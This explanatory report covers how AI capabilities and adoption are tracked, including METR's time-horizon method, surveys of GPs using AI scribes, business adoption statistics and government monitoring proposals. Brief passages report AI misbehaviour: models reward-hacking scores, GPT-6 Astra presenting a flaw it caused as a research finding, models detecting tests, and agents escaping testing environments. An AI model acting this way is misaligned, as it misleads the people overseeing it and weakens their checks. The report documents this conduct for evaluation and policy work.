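# Tracking AI capabilities and adoption for preparedness: purposes and risks

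## What tracking AI means and who does it

Tracking AI means repeatedly measuring what AI systems can do and how widely people use them. Specialist groups test the systems, statistical offices ask firms whether they use the technology, universities compile yearbooks of figures from other sources, and companies that sell AI publish statistics about their own customers. Much of this work aims to help institutions plan ahead. For example, a health ministry that learns early that family doctors have started using a new AI tool can write guidance, train staff or set money aside before the consequences arrive. Having such plans, people and resources ready in advance is usually called *preparedness*.

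Trackers mostly measure two things, which are easy to confuse. *Capability* is what an AI system can do under stated test conditions. *Adoption* is who uses AI, how often and for what. Both differ from *impact*, which is how that use changes people's work, health or lives. The three are less closely related than one might expect, as the example of a doctor's surgery shows.

### One tool in a doctor's surgery

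One example is the AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Someone could test its capability by playing it a hundred recorded consultations and counting the mistakes in its notes. Its adoption is what share of doctors use it, and for how many of their patients. Its impact might be fewer evenings spent typing, more appointments, or a wrong dose in the record that nobody spotted.

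Adoption can fall even when the software has not become worse. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). Of these, 40% were using a scribe and another 23% had used one and stopped. When the 136 who had stopped gave their reasons, 32% named a lack of support from their practice, 28% named legal liability, and only 10% said they saw too little benefit. In June 2025 NHS England, which runs the English health service, had written to GPs asking them not to use scribes that fell short of its data and safety standards. A request like this can reduce adoption without any change to the software.

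Adoption also depends on more than capability. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, a study by a British health think tank with the GPs' professional body, found that 31% of GPs in England used AI tools, compared with 9% in Northern Ireland. AI scribes presumably take notes equally well in both places. Doctors in the study's focus groups also described some English health boards that forbid all AI use and others that encourage it. If a developer halved its scribe's error rate, reported adoption would still be zero in an area with a ban, though some doctors might use it without saying so.

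Impact is even harder to infer from capability and adoption. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice (2025)* describes a two-month randomized trial in which 238 physicians got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or no scribe. The doctors used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. Compared with the group that had no scribe, Nabla's users cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5%, while DAX's users cut it by 1.7%, which chance could easily explain. The scribe that doctors used more often therefore showed the smaller time saving, although the margins of error overlap and the trial does not establish that Nabla is the better product.

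Somebody then has to decide how to use the saved time. British policymakers hoped it would go to extra appointments, but GPs in the Nuffield Trust's focus groups said they mostly used it to rest and work less overtime. This is arguably a good impact, but not the one the government planned. If practice managers filled the time with more patients instead, the effect on waiting times would change even though the software and the number of users stayed the same.

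The choice of measure also matters. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearbook of AI data from the Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites physicians who reported spending up to 83% less time on notes. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a modest reduction among more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes, compared with 6,770 who did not. The second result deserves more weight because it comes from a comparison with colleagues at the same institutions, while the 83% figure is the top of a range of doctors' own reports.

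### Measuring once and measuring repeatedly

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic propose that governments build the capacity to measure and monitor AI. They define *measurement* as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, so a measurement does not have to be exact. *Monitoring*, for which "tracking" is the everyday word, is measurement continued over time to show changes.

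Monitoring is more demanding because the method has to stay the same while the thing it measures changes. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that asks about 1,000 British GPs the same core questions each year through the same doctors' website. The share who said they used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text) in their clinical work was 20% in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 52% in January 2026. (The paper puts the last rise at 24 percentage points, but its yearly figures imply 27.) The respondents are volunteers, so the true share could be quite different. But the survey recruited them in the same way each time, so a change in who answered is a less likely explanation for the doubling within a year.

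A trend drawn from two unconnected surveys is much less reliable. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using AI scribes in August 2025. The following May, Derksen and colleagues published a figure of 40%, nearly three times as high. Growth in use and differences between the two groups of doctors may both contribute to the gap, but the two percentages alone are not enough to tell how much.

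The standard tool for measuring capability is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare AI systems. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Clark explained the need for benchmarks by imagining that carmakers had never agreed on horsepower. One firm could have advertised its engine in "foxpower" and another in "flypower", and buyers could not have compared them. But a benchmark's tasks stay the same while systems improve, so nearly all systems end up scoring close to the maximum and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

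The *time horizon* is one attempt at a scale with more room at the top. It comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled professionals to do a large set of computing tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system, six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through one half. In symbols, if *t* is the time a human expert needs and *h* is the horizon, the predicted chance of success is

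1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β is a positive number that sets how steeply success drops off as tasks get longer. Put *t* equal to *h* and the answer is one half, whatever β is. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)^β has to equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is always the shorter of the two.

People often misread this number, and much of METR's own page is devoted to correcting them. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly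 from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

### Who tracks what

METR is one of several groups that focus on capability. In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR does not try to cover everything. A single evaluation takes at least a week or two, and the group tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the strongest systems.

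Epoch AI, a research organization, looks for trends across many measures. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three metrics but notes that all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers can train their systems more easily because a computer can check the answers. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests advanced systems for abilities that affect public safety, such as breaking into computer networks.

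Official bodies are more involved in tracking adoption. The US Census Bureau has asked American businesses about their use of AI since 2023, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, includes the subject in its regular survey of how firms use technology. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gathers data and national policies in its AI Policy Observatory. These bodies can draw proper samples, which the surveys of doctors mostly could not. But they are usually slower, and their questions are so broad that a firm may answer "yes" whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or has a single employee who uses it.

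Unlike statistical offices, AI companies can see what people type into their chatbots. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published analyses of how customers use these products. The analyses are probably the most detailed evidence on use that exists, but outsiders can do very little to check them, and each company sees only its own customers.

The AI Index, Stanford's yearbook, brings these kinds of tracking together. It warns that organizations "with a stake in the technology's success" produce much of the field's data, and it presents itself as a neutral alternative. It is independent in that no AI company publishes it, but its data providers include Epoch AI, LinkedIn, GitHub and the consultancy McKinsey, and its steering committee has members from Anthropic and Google. Clark, a committee member, helped create the Index and write the 2021 proposal on government monitoring. These connections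 don't make the figures wrong, but they mean that a number that appears in three places may come from a single measurement, and that some of the people who track AI are also involved in building it.

Some organizations try to score preparedness itself. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) lists half a dozen existing indexes, including one from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that covers 174 countries and one from the consultancy Oxford Insights that covers 188. The IMF's index rates digital infrastructure, workers' skills and regulation. These surely help, but a country could do well on all of them and still have no plan for a shock such as a sudden fall in hiring at call centres.

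### How the tracking began

The modern effort to track AI started small about a decade ago. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, began an experiment in measuring AI progress. Its staff collected published test results from blog posts, review articles and research papers in one online notebook and invited researchers to add more. In its launch statement, EFF asked, "what is the ratio of hype to real progress?" Its interest was mainly in policy, and it wanted lawmakers, journalists and the public to see risks coming "rather than playing catch-up with the technology".

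The first AI Index, published the same year, made much the same complaint. It opened by warning that without data people were "flying blind" in their conversations and decisions about AI (quoted in Gray, 2017).

Governments then began tracking AI too. The European Commission launched a monitoring service called AI Watch in December 2018, arguing that officials needed accurate forecasts and timelines to prepare policy for new AI systems. When the OECD opened its observatory, it and the Commission agreed to keep their information consistent, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI policy observatory and announces co-operation with EU*. AI Watch ran until 2022, and its dashboards contain no data from after 2020, according to the Commission's *AI Watch* page. A successor, the Scientific AI Hub, has taken over the research. Monitoring loses most of its value when the updates stop, and the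 AI Watch dashboards contain nothing about ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022.

AI tracking changed when governments began setting up their own institutes in 2023. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up similar bodies within about a year of the British one. The early projects had mostly gathered results published by others, but the British institute runs its own tests, sometimes on systems that companies have not yet released. A government can now learn about a capability before the public does.

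### Two claims about tracking

Most of these projects rest on the claim that tracking helps people prepare, regardless of their opinion of AI. For example, a hospital manager who favors AI scribes and a medical regulator who distrusts them both need to know how many doctors use them and how often the scribes' notes are wrong.

The rival claim is that tracking makes AI look more important or more advanced than it is. *Against the METR graph*, published by the news site Transformer, describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly repost screenshots of the time-horizon chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR says on its own page that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far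 shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on such charts imply. Both claims could be true, since the same chart can help a hospital plan its staffing and help a start-up oversell its product.

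## What capability and adoption figures show and what they miss

A score of 70% on a benchmark can show that one AI system is better than another, but not how much better or what it could do in an office. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon as a more intuitive measure, since most people can picture four hours of a programmer's work. The time horizon still depends on many choices about tasks, testers and statistics. Adoption figures depend on similar choices, and changing the survey question can change the share of firms counted as using AI from a small minority to a majority.

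### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR begins by collecting tasks that take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours and that a computer can mark. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the set's expansion in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours. Each task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems would count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Repairing a complicated program in which every fix exposes another fault is a better example of a long task.

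METR then measures how long people take. Its testers have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and they work as fast as they can. METR ignores their failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours 20 minutes. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

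Next, METR connects the model to a *scaffold*, which is software that lets the model use tools and keep working over many steps. Staff try different scaffolds on a small practice set before the real test. After the test, they look for *reward hacks*, cases where a model scored well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct those scores.

METR fits the success curve to the corrected scores using logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the values of *h* and β that best match the model's successes and failures. If *h* = 4 hours and β = 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so the 50% time horizon is four hours. To estimate the margin of error, METR repeats the calculation thousands of times on random redraws of its tasks and runs.

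Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a trend. In the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A curve with a constant doubling time fit the data much better than a straight line.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published new results from a set of tasks that includes much longer ones and some that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading systems can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original pace.

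Nine months after the original paper came out, one of its main authors wrote for METR that the long-run trend pointed to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the horizon started at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach that length in about seven and a half months, around mid-2027. An agency that had planned around the long-run trend would have roughly three years less to prepare than it expected.

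Specialists have found the pace of progress hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast "much too conservative". The November figure of a working week is close to 40 hours.

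Doubling times are easy to confuse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but that chart showed seven. Four months is closer to METR's January estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023. When METR counted only models released since 2024, it got 89 days. The November figure of about 110 days falls between those two estimates, so it isn't by itself evidence that progress has sped up again since January.

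The results on judgment were weaker. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The test designs have improved somewhat. METR rated the best ones from a year ago "clearly below the bar", and it rates those of Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how quickly models are improving at them. Matt Putz of METR said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (quoted in Faisal).

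Longer tasks cause a different problem, because timing a person on a 40-hour task means paying a professional for a week, and the attempt may fail. METR therefore relies mostly on estimates of how long people would take. It is also running out of tasks that AI models can't do. When a model succeeds at almost every task in the set, the task length at which its success rate would fall to half is among or beyond the longest tasks, where METR has little data. That is why its estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

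### Criticisms of the method and METR's replies

A range that wide makes a single model's horizon a poor basis for a decision. The METR author says the error was historically about a factor of two in each direction and has grown since, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Changing the tasks also changes the measured horizon, even when the model stays the same. When METR switched to its larger task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of the older GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

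The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. METR treats its figure for how long each task takes a person as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or is an educated guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to account for this uncertainty. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two testers moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which suggest that a task takes longer than the successful times imply, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

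If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. METR's author reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, warned that the group may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger testers, which the available data could not settle.

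Critics also object that METR's testers are not typical workers. METR agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, and people who already knew the project would finish sooner. But it says it aims to compare AI with a capable newcomer, and that treating all the tasks consistently matters more than finding the perfect tester.

Measured time horizons depend more on the subject tested than on who does the testing. In follow-up work, METR found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A system with a five-hour horizon in programming would therefore have a horizon of three to eight minutes in screen-based work. Someone who used the programming figure to plan for automation in an insurance office, where staff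 spend most of their time filling in forms on screen, would greatly overestimate what the system could do.

Progress may also be faster in some fields than in others. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three metrics but not on another test, WeirdML, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. METR's tasks and those behind the speed-up have answers that a computer can mark, so results on them may overstate how quickly AI is improving at work that is harder to mark automatically, such as choosing a research topic or calming an angry customer.

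Real jobs are also "messier" than METR's tasks. Instructions are vague, important information is in a colleague's head, and nobody has written down what a good result looks like. METR accepts this criticism and has evidence for it. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on the messier tasks in their set. In later work, success rates dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of having a program check it.

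Each programming job in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark has a price. Expensive jobs should generally take longer, so a time-horizon curve would predict lower success on them, but OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's success rate. METR's author writes, "I still don't know why this is." The time-horizon method assumes that human working time is a good guide to a task's difficulty for AI, and the SWE-Lancer result suggests that this isn't true of every collection of tasks.

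The time horizon is also based on a 50% success rate. An assistant that fails half the time can still be useful if its mistakes are easy to spot, as when a program fails to run, but it is much less useful for calculating drug doses. According to a METR publication, some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. In the earlier example with a four-hour horizon, the 80% horizon is one hour and the 99% horizon is less than two and a half minutes.

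That last figure comes only from the formula. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 varied tasks in each band of task lengths, and almost all of them would have to be free of mistakes. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of faulty instructions, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon, because the 80% and 50% trends have been very similar. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two horizons are not independent measurements. Both come from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable values. Improvement on hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model is no worse at short tasks.

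### How benchmark results compare with real work

Epoch AI has tried a more direct approach by giving AI systems its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff marked the results against the standards they would apply to a colleague. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of those standards on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

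A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected all of these pieces of work or sent them back for revision, and somebody would have had to find the mistakes first. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important discovery about the models it was testing. A manager who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it.

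Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. Two of the six had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, but even they did not do the work of one small research organization to that standard.

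Epoch's average understates progress in one respect. The team removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps the test difficult, but it also keeps the average down. If Epoch kept doing this for years, the average could stay around 65% while AI took over more and more of its work. Counting the removed tasks as well would help readers track automation at Epoch.

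AI companies have begun to publish similar evidence about their own staff. OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on where such systems still perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks related to inference (running a finished model).

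The two posts are compatible. A system can complete some tasks that take several days and still fail more than half of those that take an afternoon, especially if the longer tasks are well defined. But a planner who had read only the September announcement would probably have expected a better result in November.

Naam used the companies' internal data to test forecasts based on METR's chart. At 80% success, Naam puts the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's results were 33 and 41 times as long, or nearly nine hours for OpenAI's model and about six for Google's.

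These long horizons are estimates that Naam made by converting the models' ECI scores into hours on METR's scale. Naam's post also gives much larger ratios, 133 and 177, which compare the companies' data with an estimated 26.7 hours for the leading model on 1 September. The two smaller ratios are the fairer comparison because they match each company's internal results with an estimate for the same model.

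The company's 46% result provides a rough check on the figure for OpenAI, though the two may not describe the same model. If a system succeeds on 80% of 16-minute tasks and 46% of three-hour tasks, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about two hours 20 minutes. That value is plausible, so the two results are consistent. It is also about one-seventeenth of the working week in METR's update, which supports Naam's main point that horizons are much shorter in real work. The gap looks smaller at 50% success than at 80%.

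Part of the gap may come from impossible requests in the companies' data rather than from the models' limitations, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests were impossible, a system would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With β = 1, that would cut the measured 80% horizon to a quarter of its true length. METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its set, but a company's records of everyday work will probably contain some.

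Naam concludes that the charts are "badly misleading". That is a fair criticism of people who use METR's chart to predict when AI will do whole jobs, but less fair to the measurement itself, since METR has said from the start that its tasks are tidier than real work. Naam's second claim, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict, is a bigger challenge to METR. METR defends its method by saying that the trend holds up even when individual horizons are wrong. If performance at work is growing at a different rate, then even the trend doesn't carry over to what most planners care about. Four months of data from one company are too few to settle this, and a second year of the same records would help a great deal.

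### Four ways to measure adoption

OpenAI's researchers use AI agents throughout the day, often several at once, and some run up computing bills of $23,000 a day. A typical business survey would count OpenAI as one firm that uses AI, the same as a bakery whose owner once asked a chatbot to write an advertisement.

In a business survey, a statistical office randomly selects firms from its official register, sends them a questionnaire and weights the replies so that small and large firms count in the right proportions. One person usually answers for the whole firm. According to the OECD, 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025, but these statistics generally leave out firms with fewer than ten employees.

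The US Census Bureau includes those very small firms. It originally asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Just under 4% said yes in autumn 2023, and about 10% did in September 2025. That is half the OECD's figure for the same year, but the short period, the narrow question and the many tiny businesses would all have lowered the American rate. The growth of the two series is safer to compare than their levels, and both more than doubled in two years.

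Surveys of individuals can show how often people use AI and for what, including use that managers don't know about, such as an employee drafting emails with a chatbot on a private phone. But the answers depend on memory and honesty. Someone whose employer forbids AI may deny using it, and someone else may not realize that the suggested replies in an email program come from AI. The results also depend on who takes part. If an online survey attracts people who like new technology, a larger sample will not correct the bias.

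Usage logs don't depend on people's memory, because an AI company's computers record every request. Analysts usually sort the requests into categories, often with another AI model, and count how many concern programming, schoolwork or health. This shows how intensively people use a product and what they want from it. But logs count accounts and messages rather than people, and one person may have three accounts while a family may share one. Logs also leave out everyone who doesn't use the product, so analysts need other data to estimate the share of nurses or small firms that use AI.

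Heavy use of AI doesn't prove the work is going faster. In its September post, OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much. Research has other bottlenecks, including the need for people to decide which results are worth pursuing.

The fourth method looks for traces of AI in published writing. Chatbots use some words and phrases more often than people do, so those words become more common in a collection of documents as more authors use AI. Researchers can estimate the AI share from the size of the increase. Let *p* be the share of sentences that contain a certain word in documents from before chatbots, *q* the share in text that a chatbot has written, and *s* the share in the new documents. If a fraction *a* of the new sentences comes from AI, then

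*s* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *aq*, and so *a* = (*s* − *p*) / (*q* − *p*)

A word might appear in 1% of sentences in a government's old press releases, 11% of sentences a chatbot writes on the same subjects, and 3% of sentences in this year's press releases. The estimated share of this year's sentences written by AI would then be (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%. In practice, researchers would combine hundreds of words, because a single word could become more common for some other reason.

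This method is useful for government documents because it needs no cooperation from the officials who wrote them. Researchers might find signs of AI writing in a ministry's press releases even though the ministry reports that its staff don't use chatbots. However, the estimate applies to the whole collection and is weak evidence about any one document. Officials may edit out the typical phrases, and people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it. The typical phrases also change with new models, so researchers have to keep updating their samples of AI writing. The method also misses any use that adds no text to the documents, such as asking a chatbot to summarize a report.

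### One town with eight adoption rates

A made-up example shows how much the choice of question can matter. A town has 100 firms and 1,000 workers. Ten large firms have 55 workers each, and 90 small firms have five each. Eight large firms and 12 small ones officially use AI, but only eight of these 20 use it to make their products or serve customers. The other 12 use it for tasks like bookkeeping. In another 35 firms, some workers use chatbots without their manager's knowledge.

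In the past year, 300 workers have used AI for their jobs. Of these, 150 use it every week, including 50 who use it every day. The daily users rely on it for 20% of their tasks, and the other 100 weekly users for 5%. Everyone else uses it too rarely to matter. If all the workers do the same number of tasks, AI is involved in as many tasks as 15 workers would do (50 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.05), which is 1.5% of the town's total.

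| What the survey counts | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Firms where anyone uses AI, with or without permission | 55% |
| Workers employed by a firm that officially uses AI | 50% |
| Workers who used AI for their job in the past year | 30% |
| Firms that officially use AI for any purpose | 20% |
| Workers who use AI every week | 15% |
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | 8% |
| Workers who use AI every day | 5% |
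| Tasks in which AI is involved | 1.5% |

All eight rates are correct. The second is much higher than the fourth because large firms employ more people and are more likely to use AI. In a national survey of 1,000 randomly chosen firms, a rate of 20% would have a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. Asking only about goods and services would lower the town's rate by 12 points. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, but it would not show which question is the right one to ask.

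The right question to ask depends on the decision. If the town council wants to offer training in the safe use of chatbots, it needs to know about the 300 workers who have tried AI, including those who keep quiet about it. If it is worried about job losses, the share of tasks done with AI is more relevant. Suppose that next year the same people use AI on the same days but for twice as many tasks. The last figure in the table would rise to 3%, but the other seven would not change, so a council that relied on the usual survey of firms would miss the increase.

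## Why tracking can help people who disagree about AI

People with opposite opinions of AI face different decisions and, like the town council, need different figures. Tracking therefore helps them all only if measurements can inform each of those decisions. Whittlestone and Clark argued for government monitoring in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT was released.

### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark complained that governments knew too little about AI and found it out too late. Officials use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but to learn about AI they usually called a meeting of experts. Companies could therefore release facial recognition systems and tools for faking videos before governments were ready to scrutinize them. Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could have avoided such surprises, because researchers had been developing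 these technologies for well over a decade.

Much of the data already existed. AI researchers post their papers online and compare their systems on shared benchmarks, and outsiders can often estimate how much computing power a system needed. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The following year NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like these continuously because companies keep updating their products.

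A regulator could use the results to check that a system still met the rules after an update. A research funder could look for fields where few people worked but benchmark scores were rising, or where researchers published a lot but scores barely moved. Ministers could compare their country's AI research with that of other countries. Officials could also get early warning of trouble, such as a sudden increase in research on AI for cyberattacks, which might persuade them to spend more on defense.

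The claim that the data already exist is weaker than it was in 2021. Whittlestone and Clark ruled out special access to companies' internal information and imagined officials testing whatever an ordinary customer could buy. But little public information exists about a model that a company has built and not yet released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also warns that models now more often recognize when they are being tested, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A government that wants early warning now probably needs the companies' cooperation or a law that requires them to share information.

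### Three predictions, five years later

Whittlestone and Clark predicted three things that would happen if governments ignored their proposal. These predictions are hard to score because governments have adopted parts of the proposal, including the testing institutes and the business surveys.

They predicted that companies would exploit the lack of measurement to release products that harmed other people, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but that there is limited systematic data on how often this happens. Most efforts to manage the risks are still voluntary. There is less evidence that companies deliberately exploited the lack of measurement. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices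 develop biological weapons.

Whittlestone and Clark also expected the knowledge gap between companies and governments to grow until unwelcome surprises led to rushed, badly informed laws. Such surprises have since happened, and the December 2026 OECD article *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, by Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, describes AI agents from several leading companies escaping their testing environments. It lists the information gap between policymakers and industry among the main difficulties.

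But the US Congress mostly didn't pass the hurried laws. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan complain that they were "yet to see concrete federal action" even on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency requirements. They do worry that a slow legislature makes it tempting for a president to act alone, so hurried policy could still come from the president.

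The last prediction was that private companies would fill the gap with measurements that suited their commercial interests. Companies have filled much of it. Twelve published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and Clark's employer, Anthropic, is among those that publish usage data. Their motives are harder to judge. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, which suggests that the company doesn't want to keep measurement to itself. Microsoft also wants governments to build on standards that the industry is already developing. Whittlestone and Clark had warned that industry might capture the standards and end up assessing its own work, although Microsoft says governments should keep authority over the requirements.

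Overall, the predictions were more accurate about who would hold the information than about what governments would do without it. They don't show that more monitoring would have led to better policy, which would also have required somebody to use the measurements.

### When information is worth having

In decision theory, information is valuable to someone if at least one thing it might show would change what they do. Its value is how much better they would do, on average, by seeing it before they choose. A result that only makes them more confident in the same choice has no value in this sense. The definition applies equally to people who like AI and people who hate it.

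A tracking program can produce excellent figures and still be useless if nobody acts on them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) looks at a company that tested its AI agents and argues that evaluation is valuable only for the repairs that depend on it. The company received findings every two weeks but changed the live system only three times in five months. It might have gained more from extra repair work than from further testing, unless it was bundling many repairs into each release. Whittlestone and Clark feared a similar failure in government, where a new measurement body might have no real connection to the officials who make decisions. They suggested starting with small projects, each meeting a clear need in a particular part of government.

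Suppose a city official is enthusiastic about AI and wants it to answer residents' phone calls. The city's call-centre contract is about to end, and she can renew it for one year or, at a lower price, for three. She should choose one year if AI already handles nine out of ten calls in similar cities, but three years is probably the better deal if it handles only half. A time horizon for programming tasks would not help her much. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that people can judge results against their own goals more easily when they know who is using AI, where and for what. She will also have to justify the spending later. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that organizations need good evidence to decide whether a system deserves more money, as well as whether it may operate.

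People who oppose advanced AI and want governments to restrain it have to decide when governments should step in. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should act before developers build catastrophically dangerous systems and before AI can automate AI research. Governments can't meet that deadline without knowing how close it is, so the paper calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. It also notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Opponents of AI therefore have as much reason as enthusiasts to want better benchmarks.

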